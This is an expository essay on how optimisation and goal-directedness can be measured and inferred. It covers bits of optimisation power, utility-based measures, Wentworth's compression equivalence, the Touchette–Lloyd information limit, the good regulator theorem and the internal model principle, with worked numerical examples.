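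Demski is unsure whether the distinction separates two kinds of object or two ways of analysing them, since a chess program can usefully be studied both ways. The distinction is still useful here because it separates the process that produced a plant from the way the plant now works.

### What built a system and what drives it now

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint separates a tree's growth from selection among trees, and a thought experiment supports this. If a forester made sure that every tree left exactly the same number of surviving seedlings, selection among the trees would stop, but each tree would still grow and replace its lost branches. Conversely, selection goes on in the prisoner's dilemma even if each individual has one fixed behaviour and never corrects anything.

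A behaviour that helped an organism's ancestors survive can harm the organism when its surroundings change. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach this is usually the sea, so hatchlings with this behaviour tended to survive. Near a town, the same behaviour takes them towards the street lights. The turtles respond to light because of past selection, but where they go depends on the light they see now.

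Some philosophers use past selection to define what a trait is for. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later developed theories of this kind for biology, in which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because ancestral hearts helped their owners to reproduce by pumping, not by thumping. These theories also explain how a trait can fail. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on its ancestry and not on what it does now.

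An account of function based on past selection can explain the honeybee's sting, which is a problem for accounts based on self-maintenance. The sting has the function of defending the colony if bees that stung intruders protected relatives who carried the same genes.

The theory has problems of its own. William Harvey worked out what the heart does in the seventeenth century without knowing anything about natural selection. Defenders can answer that he discovered the heart's function without knowing what made it the function, as people identified water before they knew its chemistry. The theory also implies that a useful new mutation has no function when it first appears, and that if an exact copy of a living animal came together by chance, none of its parts would have a function. That last implication is harder to defend, because the copy's heart would keep it alive just as well as any other.

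The main alternative bases functions on present self-maintenance. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* (2026) identifies a gap in this approach. The systems that regulate an organism are partly independent of the processes they regulate, so the organism's present organisation does not fully determine what they do, and something else has to explain where their goals come from. Past selection could explain how those goals arose, but not how the organism pursues them.

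Defenders of selection-based theories also disagree about how far back to look. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection spread largely because defectors received 5 from each cooperator they met. Once the cooperators have gone, defection persists because any cooperator that appears earns 0 while the defectors around it earn 1. If a trait's function depends on why it first spread, the function of defection is to exploit cooperators. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that a trait's function depends on recent selection instead. On that view, the function of defection is to avoid being exploited.

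## Measuring optimisation in bits

Biologists can compare how strongly selection favours two types of bacteria, but fitness doesn't apply to a ball in a valley or a program that finds a square root. Researchers in agent foundations have looked for a unit that would measure optimisation in all of these cases, as the bit measures information.

Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank the possible outcomes, and let *P* be the probability that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have come about by default, without any optimisation. The optimisation power is then

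−log₂ *P* bits.

Suppose there are eight outcomes, all equally likely by default, and a process brings about the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so *P* is 1/4 and the process scores 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

Outcomes often tie. If we flip three coins and rank the results by the number of heads, the scores are:

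| Heads | Default probability of at least this many | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 |

The third head adds 2 bits, more than the first two together. With ten coins, ten heads score 10 bits but nine score only about 6.5, because there are ten ways to get exactly nine. Because the score is a logarithm, we can add the scores of independent achievements. A process that hits a one-in-four target and an independent one-in-eight target has achieved a one-in-32 result, which scores 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

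Bits of optimisation are different from the bits of entropy that a process releases into its surroundings. In Yudkowsky's example, a switch will determine whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the safe setting achieves one bit of optimisation and releases at least one bit of entropy as harmless waste heat. The two amounts match here, but erasing 64 random bits releases 64 bits of entropy and achieves no optimisation if nobody prefers one setting of those bits to another.

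Yudkowsky describes the score as how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if no optimisation process were present, and infers that a high score is strong evidence of such a process. However, a reader pointed out that if any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against there being one, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 attempts. The evidence depends on how probable the result is both with and without an optimiser, and the score measures only the probability without one.

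### Moving up an ordering

Yudkowsky ranked outcomes by an agent's preferences. In the *Draft*, Altair applies the same arithmetic to any ordering of states, so the measure also works for a probe rolling into a crater, which has no preferences. The default probabilities let us compare the strength of two processes, which we can't do with an ordering alone. The ordering still can't be invented to fit the result.

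Altair calls the score of a single state its absolute optimization. It measures how far up the ordering the state is, regardless of how it got there, so a room that has always been tidy scores the same as one just tidied. Altair treats optimisation itself as a change, measured by relative optimization, which is the later state's score minus the earlier state's. Three coins that go from one head to three gain 3 − 0.19 = 2.81 bits, and they lose the same amount if they go back. Dovetail reserves the term "optimisation power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. If the coins take two seconds to change, that is about 1.4 bits a second.

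Absolute optimization has a slightly awkward zero point. The worst state scores 0 and every other state scores more, so chance alone appears to produce some optimization on average. For example, a state picked at random from eight equally likely ones scores about 1.09 bits on average. Altair would have expected an average state to score zero and the worst to score less than zero, but compares the problem to voltage, where only differences matter.

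A state's rank depends only on the state itself, not on what it leads to. For Altair's sample-return rocket, samples that are safely aboard before launch rank no higher than samples that have just blown up. The rocket therefore gains all its bits on arrival, and the result depends on when we measure. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* notes that we can measure a process with a fixed number of steps at its last step, but a process with no end requires some way to combine the ranks of all the states along its trajectory. Bits can be averaged, unlike ranks, but very different sets of outcomes can have the same average. Three coins that show three heads a third of the time and none otherwise average 1 bit, the same as three coins that always show two.

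### The default distribution

A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* repeats this standard example and then questions what "a million random tries" means.

Treating all conceivable outcomes as equally likely does not work. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a vast number in which they break in different ways. If the lawful outcome ranks highest, every process gets a huge score just for obeying the laws of physics. Giving the impossible outcomes a default probability of zero solves this, but someone then has to supply probabilities for the rest.

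Altair offers several defaults for the rocket. We could treat it as equally likely to be anywhere in the space around both planets, assume only that its fuel releases a certain amount of energy, or consider only the orbits that start from its launch site with that energy. The more we assume, the less surprising a safe arrival tends to be. Yudkowsky observes that people make such assumptions without noticing. If you find a solution obvious, you regard it as probable and give little credit for finding it, even though a chimpanzee might never find it.

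Garrett Baker, commenting on the 2023 post, objected that this measure makes optimisation depend on the observer's ignorance. Someone who writes an optimisation algorithm knows where it will end up, so its success doesn't surprise them and it seems to score zero bits. Altair replied that observers have to calculate the surprise as if there were no optimisation process, whatever they actually believe.

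Another comment in the discussion gives the example of a builder who is certain that their room-tidying robot will work, but thinks that without it there would be only a 1 in 2,048 chance of finding the room tidy. The robot scores 11 bits. The builder's confidence in the robot doesn't affect the score, but the score would rise if the builder became surer that the room would stay untidy without the robot.

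So a known optimiser does not score zero, but the figure of 1 in 2,048 is still an estimate. The same commenter suggested replacing it with a controlled experiment, in which we set up the same messy room with and without the robot. We would then observe the default instead of estimating it, but establishing a high score would take many trials. If the room stays untidy in all of 100 trials without the robot, we can be fairly confident only that its chance of becoming tidy is below 3 per cent, which is enough to establish about 5 bits. Establishing 11 bits would take about 6,000 trials.

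The experiment also requires something to remove. We can take the robot out of the room, but it is unclear what to take out of a valley with a ball in it, since the ball needs the slope to roll and friction to settle. Flint's definition avoids singling out an optimiser, but a default defined by removing something requires us to single one out again. Alternatively, we could leave the system intact and treat every state in its basin as equally likely. The score then depends on the size of the basin relative to the target. The drawback is that a program scores 64 bits for clearing a 64-bit variable.

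### Two buttons

Baker also thought that measuring optimisation by an observer's surprise was like defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair answered that Yudkowsky's formula is a measure and not a definition. Length measures how much of an object there is, but nobody defines an object as a thing that has length. In the same way, a system optimises if its state moves up an ordering, and the bits measure how much.

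Another reader objected that length seems to belong to the object in a way that these bits do not. The reader imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world for the person who presses it and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits, although it is no harder than pressing the second. The reader wanted a measure of how hard a goal is to achieve, given both the agent and its surroundings, and thought that most of the problem was working out the right default.

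Altair's distinction explains why the bits need not define optimisation. Scoring the whole system, as Altair does, also removes part of the puzzle, since something must have produced a machine that turns a button press into the best possible world. But the reader is right that the bits don't measure difficulty, effort or skill. Another reader had complained about Yudkowsky's original post that the formula ignores the number of attempts. Someone who tries a million combinations on a safe and someone who works out the right one immediately both score 19.9 bits for opening it.

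Yudkowsky accepts that measuring how impressive a solution is takes more than counting bits. Programmers had to write the chess computer Deep Blue only once, but Deep Blue had to search for good moves in every game.

### From ranks to utilities

The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought the first case should count as more optimisation. A measure needs a utility function, not just an ordering, to distinguish the two cases.

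Altair doubts that optimisation requires a utility function. Suppose the states from worst to best are A, B, C, D and E. An agent in state C can choose between a 70 per cent chance of D with a 30 per cent chance of B, and a 60 per cent chance of E with a 40 per cent chance of A. The ordering does not determine which gamble is better, so the agent needs utilities to choose. Gradient descent involves no such choice, because it just moves downhill.

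Utilities also have no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change its choices, so it shouldn't change how much the agent has optimised.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel first tried subtracting the worst outcome's utility from every utility, then replacing *P* with the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. The result doesn't depend on the utility scale's zero or unit, but the measure fails on their own example of three outcomes. The worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, so the best and second best together always contribute all of it, and the second best scores −log₂ 1 = 0 bits however good it is.

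The score also depends on outcomes that cannot happen. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 9 and 10, the best contributes 10/19 of the total and scores 0.93 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000,000 raises this to 1.58 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the measure because of this sensitivity, though they thought such an outcome would lower the score towards zero, when under their formula the score rises towards Yudkowsky's.

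### Wentworth's equivalence

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), Wentworth linked utilities to bits in another way. An efficient code uses short descriptions for probable states and long ones for improbable states, as Morse code uses one dot for E and four symbols for Q. A state with probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits. Wentworth chooses these probabilities to match a utility function, so that the best states have the shortest descriptions, whereas people normally choose them to match the world.

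In base 2, each state *x* gets a probability proportional to 2^*u*(*x*), where *u*(*x*) is its utility. Its description then takes

log₂ *Z* − *u*(*x*) bits,

where *Z* is the sum of 2^*u* over all the states. Since *Z* is the same for every state, raising expected utility by a certain amount shortens the expected description by exactly that amount. When builders turn a pile of lumber into a house, they make the world shorter to describe in a code designed for worlds with houses.

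However, the number of bits depends on the unit of utility:

| Outcome | Utility | Description | Utility doubled | New description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 2.81 bits | 0 | 4.39 bits |
| Middle | 1 | 1.81 bits | 2 | 2.39 bits |
| Best | 2 | 0.81 bits | 4 | 0.39 bits |

Moving from the worst outcome to the best saves 2 bits with the first set of utilities and 4 with the second, although both sets represent the same preferences. Wentworth noted that a family of codes fits any utility function, one for each positive multiple of that function. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes, the equivalence is exact, but the bits it produces are just units of utility.

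A reader of Wentworth's post objected to equating optimisation with compression. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and you dislike 2⁹⁸ of them, scattered at random, and like the rest equally. Specifying one of the states you like still takes 99.58 bits, so moving the world into them barely narrows the possibilities. By Yudkowsky's measure, the move counts as only 0.42 bits of optimisation if all the states are equally likely by default. The objection is correct about the number of states, but Wentworth's equivalence concerns utilities. If the utilities are 0 and 1, moving from a disliked state to a liked one shortens the description in Wentworth's code by 1 bit, and if they are 0 and 1,000, it shortens it by 1,000 bits.

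The unit might mean something in a system that usually but not always chooses better options, because there it would affect behaviour. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) analyses an idealised version, called a Boltzmann optimizer. It multiplies each state's default probability by *e*^(*kg*), where *g* is the state's value and *k* is the "optimizing power", then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. When *k* is 0, the probabilities stay at their defaults. In an example with four states, setting *k* to 1 makes the two best states more likely, and setting it to 10 makes only the best one more likely. But doubling every value and halving *k* produces the same behaviour, so *k* has no meaning until somebody fixes the unit of value.

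### Conditions that leave only expected utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, next listed the properties that a good measure should have. The measure assigns a score to an action, given the default distribution over outcomes, the distribution that results from the action, and a utility function. They proposed six formal conditions:

1. Small changes to the distributions or the utilities change the score only slightly.
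2. Multiplying the utilities by a positive number leaves the score the same.
3. Adding a constant to the utilities leaves the score the same.
4. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero.
5. An action with a higher expected utility has a higher score.
6. A random mixture of two actions scores the weighted average of their scores.

They added an informal seventh condition, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. In particular, it should not just be expected utility.

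They then proved that any measure meeting the first six conditions is expected utility with a particular zero and unit. Condition 6 makes an action's score the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, and condition 5 makes these averages rank actions as expected utility does. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that two functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero and unit, so the outcome scores are the original utilities with a new zero and unit. Condition 4 sets the zero at the default's expected utility, which leaves only the unit to choose.

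A commenter on their earlier post suggested using the standard deviation of utility under the default as the unit. If each head is worth one unit of utility, three heads from three coins are 1.73 standard deviations above the default mean, and 100 heads from 100 coins are 10. Yudkowsky's measure gives these outcomes 3 and 100 bits. Standard deviations are a sensible way to report a gain in expected utility, but they add no information beyond expected utility itself.

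MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel regard their result as only moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all seven conditions, since a cleverer choice of unit might still be interesting. But the formal conditions are too strict even without the seventh. If we multiply an agent's utilities by smaller and smaller positive numbers, condition 2 keeps the score the same. Once every utility is exactly zero, condition 4 requires a score of zero, but condition 1 rules out the sudden jump. The conditions therefore need an exception for utility functions that rate all outcomes equally.

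Yudkowsky's measure violates condition 5. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst has an expected utility of 2, but scores 0.79 bits on average.

One reader thought condition 5 was the mistake. A menial job may bring in more money than an armed robbery, but getting away with the robbery is harder, so the robbery might take more optimisation even for someone who cares only about income. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimisation. This is the same disagreement as the one over the two buttons, and no formula will settle it.

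The researcher Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops condition 6. For an action that raises expected utility, the score is the smallest disturbance to the default that would achieve a result at least as good. The measure of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a default *p* and a new distribution *r* is

Σ*p* log₂(*p*/*r*),

summed over all the outcomes. A robot that tidies a room and also pointlessly repaints it gets no extra credit for the paint. An action that lowers expected utility gets a negative score, equal in size to the smallest disturbance that would restore a result as good as the default.

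Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default. Raising the chance of the good one to 90 per cent scores

½ log₂(0.5/0.9) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.74 bits.

If a coin flip decides whether to take this action or do nothing, the chance of the good outcome is 70 per cent. This scores 0.13 bits, well under half the score for taking the action outright, whereas Condition 6 would require exactly half. Garrabrant's measure therefore applies to an action's whole range of possible results and does not break down into scores for single outcomes. It also gives an infinite score to an action that makes the good outcome certain, because the formula then divides by zero. Swapping *p* and *r* would avoid this, and certainty would score 1 bit, as it does by Yudkowsky's measure.

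*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead measures how well a goal predicts behaviour. To test whether something is after a piece of cheese, the method assigns a utility of 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to every other result. For each achievable expected utility, it finds the most random way of behaving that achieves it, then measures how well the best-fitting of these predicts the actual behaviour. Changing the unit of utility doesn't affect the score, because the method considers every achievable expected utility. Reversing the sign doesn't affect it either, so something that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as something that reliably gets it. This breaks condition 5, but it seems reasonable if the aim is to find out whether the result is an accident.

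### Improbable results and robust ones

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint contrasts Yudkowsky's focus on the improbability of the final configuration with his own focus on robustness. A system can do very well by one standard and very badly by the other.

Suppose a safe has a million possible settings, all equally likely by default. A machine turns each dial by a fixed amount, which happens to move the safe from its current setting to the correct one. Opening the safe scores 19.9 bits, but if someone had moved a dial by one notch beforehand, the safe would have stayed locked. Because the machine works from only one starting setting, it is not an optimising system by Flint's definition.

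A heater with a thermostat, by contrast, can score few bits and still be robust to disturbances. Suppose it protects a water pipe in a mild climate, where the pipe would stay above freezing on 99 nights out of 100 without the heater. Keeping the pipe above freezing for a night scores only about 0.014 bits, but the heater would also protect it during a cold snap or if someone left a window open.

Altair's rocket and probes differ in the same way, though less sharply. If the rocket could by default end up anywhere within 150 million kilometres of its launch site, reaching Earth scores about 44 bits. If crater floors cover a thousandth of the planet, a probe that rolls to one scores about 10 bits. But the rocket reaches Earth only if many parts work exactly as they should, while the probe reaches a crater floor almost regardless of what is inside it.

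Yudkowsky uses disturbances to decide when it is worth describing a system as an optimiser. If a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by adding that it wants to land heads. The description becomes useful when a disturbance makes us lose track of the system's intermediate steps but we can still predict where it will end up.

We can bring the two standards closer by calculating the score under many different conditions. In a climate where the pipe would freeze on 999 nights out of 1,000, the same heater scores about 10 bits a night. The machine at the safe scores 19.9 bits from one starting setting and 0 from all the others, so its average over the million settings is about 0.00002 bits. A locksmith who can work out the combination from any setting averages 19.9 bits.

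## How much can be achieved without information about the environment

When a system ends up in a narrow range of outcomes, an observer may want to know whether something in the system was tracking the rest of it or whether the dynamics were enough to produce that range. A locksmith who can open a safe from any of a million settings has to track the setting, because each one requires turning the dials differently. A ball can roll to the bottom of a valley from just as many places without anything adjusting to where it started.

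Ear plugs and noise-cancelling headphones differ in a similar way. Plugs muffle any sound by blocking it. Headphones pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and play an inverted copy that cancels it. They can also let some sounds through, such as voices.

A policy is a way of choosing actions. It is blind if its choices do not depend on the state of the environment, and sighted if they do. Always taking the same action is a blind policy, and so is choosing by coin toss. Engineers call blind policies open-loop control and sighted policies closed-loop control.

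### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what a policy can achieve with a given amount of information. An environment starts in state *X*, the policy takes action *A*, and the environment moves to state *Y*, with probabilities that depend on both *X* and *A*. Then

*H*(*X*) − *H*(*Y*) ≤ *B* + *I*(*X*; *A*).

*H* is entropy in bits, so the left side measures how much the policy narrows the range of likely states. *B*, the blind limit, is the largest entropy reduction any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution. It depends only on the dynamics and the available actions. *I*(*X*; *A*) is the mutual information between the initial state and the action, which is zero for a blind policy.

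Touchette and Lloyd's main example is a system with a single bit, which a controller can either leave alone or flip. Neither action can reduce the bit's entropy, and choosing between them at random can only increase it, so the blind limit is 0 bits. A controller that flips the bit only when it is 1 always leaves it at 0. If the bit was initially random, this removes one bit of entropy, and the controller's action carries one bit of information about the initial state. But if the controller could also reset the bit to 0 whatever its value, it could remove that entropy without measuring the bit, and the blind limit would be 1 bit.

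The safe is a larger version of the first case. Turning the dials by a fixed amount only rearranges the million settings, so the blind limit is 0. The locksmith brings every setting to the same one, which removes 19.9 bits, so the turns must carry at least 19.9 bits of information about the starting setting. A ball in a valley is like the bit with a reset. Friction and the slope narrow its range of positions on their own, so the fact that it reaches the bottom does not show that anything tracked it.

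The theorem also applies when some entropy can be removed without information about the environment. Suppose ear plugs divide the pressure of every sound by 10, which removes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of entropy from the pressure at any moment. Noise-cancelling headphones with the same padding divide it by 40, which removes about 5.3 bits. If the padding alone can remove at most 3.3 bits, the cancelling sound must carry at least 2 bits of information about the incoming pressure.

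### Why the limit holds

The original proof treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy stays constant, much as in the usual analysis of Maxwell's demon. A later proof, in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, needs only probability theory.

Consider just the occasions when a sighted policy takes one particular action, *a*. On those occasions, the initial states have some distribution of their own, and the policy does the same thing to all of them. It therefore has the same effect as a blind policy that always takes action *a* and starts from that distribution. The blind limit covers every starting distribution, so

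*H*(*X*|*a*) − *H*(*Y*|*a*) ≤ *B*,

where *H*(*X*|*a*) is the entropy of the initial state on the occasions when the policy chose *a*. Averaging over all the actions gives

*H*(*X*|*A*) − *H*(*Y*|*A*) ≤ *B*.

Learning which action the policy took cannot, on average, increase our uncertainty about the final state, so *H*(*Y*) is at least *H*(*Y*|*A*), and therefore at least *H*(*X*|*A*) − *B*. Subtracting both sides from *H*(*X*) gives

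*H*(*X*) − *H*(*Y*) ≤ *B* + *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*A*).

The last two terms are the mutual information, *I*(*X*; *A*), which completes the proof.

### A five-bit guessing game

In a game that shows how the theorem works, a computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player aims to minimise the output's entropy.

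A player who cannot see the computer's string should enter anything except 00000. If the player always enters 11111, the output is 00000 when the computer picks either 00000 or 11111, and the other 30 strings come out unchanged. The output entropy is therefore

(2/32) × log₂ 16 + (30/32) × log₂ 32 = 4.94 bits,

a little below the initial 5 bits. A player who sees the first bit can copy it and enter 1s for the rest, which brings a third string to 00000. Each further bit that the player sees and copies allows more correct guesses.

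| Bits seen | Strings that become 00000 | Output entropy | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 32 | 4.94 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 1 | 3 of 32 | 4.85 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 2 | 5 of 32 | 4.64 bits | 0.36 bits |
| 3 | 9 of 32 | 4.11 bits | 0.89 bits |
| 4 | 17 of 32 | 2.83 bits | 2.17 bits |
| 5 | 32 of 32 | 0 bits | 5 bits |

The blind limit in this game is 1 bit, not 0.06 bits. A blind player reaches it if the computer picks either 00000 or 11111 with equal probability. Entering 11111 then always produces 00000, which removes the whole bit of initial entropy.

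Suppose an observer knows the game but not what the player can see. If the player removes 0.89 bits, the observer can infer nothing about what the player sees, because a blind policy can remove more than that from some starting distribution. If the player removes 2.17 bits, the observer can infer that the player's entries carry at least 1.17 bits of information about the computer's string, though they actually carry 4 bits.

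The observer can infer more from the same policy by changing the starting distribution. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the initial entropy is 4 bits, and the player who copies the first four bits and adds a 1 always guesses correctly. The player removes all 4 bits of entropy, so the observer can infer that the player has at least 3 bits of information.

### What one bit of information can buy

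Touchette and Lloyd summarise their theorem by saying that each bit a controller gathers can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what is possible without it. The theorem limits the total reduction, though this wording is easy to misread as a limit on the reduction from each successive bit. In the guessing game, seeing the fifth bit lowers the output entropy by 2.83 bits. The theorem allows this because the first four bits had reduced the entropy by much less than they could have.

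The difference can be far larger. Suppose a box contains 100 random bits and has a combination lock with only two settings, each equally likely to be correct. The right setting changes all the bits to 0, and the wrong one leaves them unchanged. The box starts with 101 bits of entropy, including one for the combination. A blind guess is right half the time and leaves 51 bits on average, so it removes 50. Someone who can see the correct setting always removes 100, so one bit of information increases the reduction by 50 bits.

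The theorem still holds because the blind limit for the box is 100 bits, which a blind policy achieves if the correct setting is the same every time. The limit has to cover all starting distributions because, if it covered only the actual one, the theorem would falsely imply that the sighted policy can remove at most 51 bits. Covering all of them means that the theorem often underestimates how much information a policy has about the environment.

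### Information that does no good

A policy needs information about the environment to beat the blind limit, but having that information does not guarantee beating it. A player who sees all five bits in the guessing game and enters the opposite of each one never matches the computer's string. The entries carry 5 bits of information, but the output entropy stays at 5 bits, which is slightly worse than always entering 11111. No use of information would help if actions had no effect on the environment.

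A controller can also waste information by reacting too strongly. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller that measures an error with an imperfect sensor and then subtracts its reading. When the error and the sensor's noise are both normally distributed with the same variance, the reading carries half a bit of information about the error. If the controller subtracts the whole reading, it replaces the original error with sensor noise of the same variance, so the entropy does not fall. If it subtracts half the reading, the variance of the error halves and the entropy falls by the full half bit.

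Sometimes a policy needs information just to keep things as they are. In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow, so every available action may increase the entropy. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a standard example, the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with *rx*(1 − *x*). At *r* = 3.7825, *x* jumps irregularly, although it would stay at about 0.7355 if it landed there exactly. At step 50 they switched on a controller that slightly adjusted *r* whenever *x* came close to this value. The controller held *x* near 0.7355 until they switched it off at step 150, and the irregular jumps returned immediately.

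If a chaotic system doubles small differences at each step, a controller has to gather at least one bit of information per step to stop them from growing. A blind policy gathers no information, so it cannot stop them. Both the ball at the bottom of its valley and the controlled value of *x* stay within a narrow range, but only *x* needs continual measurement to do so.

### Aiming at a goal

Reducing a system's entropy does not necessarily bring it to the target. A locksmith who always left a safe's dials at the same wrong setting would remove as much entropy as one who always opened the safe. Touchette and Lloyd accept that control takes more than limiting entropy, but they regard the ability to limit it as a prerequisite.

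Replacing entropy with expected utility makes the theorem useless, because no sighted policy can then exceed the blind limit. Some combination of starting state and action gives the greatest gain in utility. A blind policy that always takes that action achieves this gain if the environment always starts in that state. The blind limit is therefore the greatest possible gain, which no average can exceed. Delvenne and Sandberg did extend the analysis to convex cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).

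A theorem from Dovetail's 2026 research fellowship instead measures how close the outcomes are to a goal distribution, *G*, which gives the desired probability of each outcome. A policy's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

*L* = average over *x* of Σ*G*(*y*) log₂(*G*(*y*)/*P*(*y*|*x*)),

where *P*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the policy leads to outcome *y* from state *x*. The loss is 0 if the outcomes match the goal distribution exactly from every starting state. If *L*₀ is the smallest loss that any blind policy can achieve, then

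*I*(*X*; *A*) ≥ *L*₀ − *L* − *c*√*L*.

The constant *c* depends on the probabilities of the starting states. The last term corrects for policies that fall short of the goal, and it is zero when *L* is 0. Some correction is necessary because a policy that makes occasional mistakes can save more information than its loss would suggest.

Suppose it rains on half of days, and someone has to go out to do a job. They can take an umbrella, leave it behind, or stay at home. The goal is to be outside and suitably equipped, with probability 1. For a goal of this kind, the loss is −log₂ of the chance of success, averaged over the two kinds of weather. The best blind policy is to toss a coin each day to decide whether to take the umbrella. This gives a one-in-two chance of success in either weather, so the loss is 1 bit.

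Someone who succeeds on 99 per cent of both wet and dry days has a loss of only 0.0145 bits. In this example, a value of 1.84 for *c* is large enough, so the correction is about 0.22 bits. The person's choices must therefore carry at least

1 − 0.0145 − 0.22 ≈ 0.76 bits

of information about the weather. A direct calculation gives a minimum of 0.92 bits, so the theorem recovers most of it.

The original theorem gives no useful bound here. Staying at home every day makes failure certain, which reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0, so the blind limit is at least 1 bit. The person who succeeds on 99 per cent of days still has 0.08 bits of uncertainty in the outcome and so removes only 0.92 bits, less than they would by staying at home. The same problem arises in any environment where one action reliably causes failure.

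The new measure is odd too, because it penalises certain failure in one situation far more than a moderate chance of failure in every situation. Someone who always takes an umbrella is suitably equipped on half of all days, just like someone who decides by tossing a coin. But the first person's loss is infinite, because their chance of success on dry days is zero.

A goal distribution can also have high entropy. A good poker player with a fairly strong hand sometimes raises, sometimes calls and sometimes folds, because opponents can exploit a player who always does the same thing. In a theorem that uses low entropy as the measure of success, this variety would count against the player.

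The inequality in this theorem holds for every choice of *G*, so it still applies when the target is chosen after the event. An observer who chooses the wrong goal may get a weak bound, but will not infer information that isn't there. The observer does need to know how the outcomes depend on the starting state, which usually takes many trials.

### The good regulator theorem

Two older results make the stronger-sounding claim that a successful controller must be, or contain, a model of what it controls. Roger Conant and the cyberneticist Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970. In their setting, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible.

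If such a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always using the response that leads to the outcome that is already more common overall. At minimum entropy, all its responses to a given state therefore lead to the same outcome, so the simplest good regulators use only one response for each state. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

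This is a very weak sense of "model". In the guessing game, a player who sees all five bits should copy them, so the player's entries mirror the computer's string. But if we changed the game so that entering 00000 always made the output 00000, the best policy could ignore the computer's string. That policy would still count as a model of the computer, because it gives one fixed response for each state.

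The theorem also assumes that the regulator can respond to the full state of the system. It shows that an ideal regulator with this information doesn't need randomness. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem instead shows when a regulator must have information, and it also applies to regulators that are far from ideal.

### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed the internal model principle in control theory in the 1970s. In its usual wording, a feedback regulator must include a dynamic model of its environment. According to an introduction to the principle in *Our Writings*, a collection of posts on agent foundations, every word of this sentence needs a footnote.

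A proportional controller illustrates the principle. If it removes half the error at each step and a constant disturbance adds 1, the error settles at 2. A running total of past errors can provide a second correction. If the controller adds a tenth of the error to the total at each step and subtracts the total from the error, the total settles at 1 and exactly cancels the disturbance. The total is the controller's internal model because it then follows the same rule as the disturbance, staying constant from one step to the next.

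If the disturbance instead grows by 0.1 at each step, one running total no longer removes the error. The total has to grow by 0.1 per step to keep up, and it does so only if the error stays at 1. To remove this error, the controller needs a second running total, so that its correction can keep growing steadily when the error is 0. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller needs a part that can produce a wave of the same frequency.

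The principle applies only to controllers that eliminate the error completely and still do so after small changes to the system. Without the second condition, careful tuning could replace the model. For example, if the original proportional controller aimed at an error of −2, the disturbance would raise the error to 0. But if the controller then removed 40 per cent of the error instead of half, the error would settle at 0.5.

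"Model" has a more substantial meaning here than in the good regulator theorem, because it refers to something inside the controller that changes by the same rule as the environment. Still, it covers only the signal that the controller has to cancel. A heating system that keeps a running total of the temperature error can hold a room at exactly 20 degrees while it stays equally cold outside, but it contains no description of the room, the weather or the people in the house.

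### From effects to internal structure

These theorems let us infer some things about a system's internals from its behaviour. If a policy exceeds the blind limit, its actions must depend on the state of the environment, so it cannot be a fixed routine. This leaves almost everything else about the mechanism open, since a wire from a sensor to a switch can carry one bit of information as well as a brain can.

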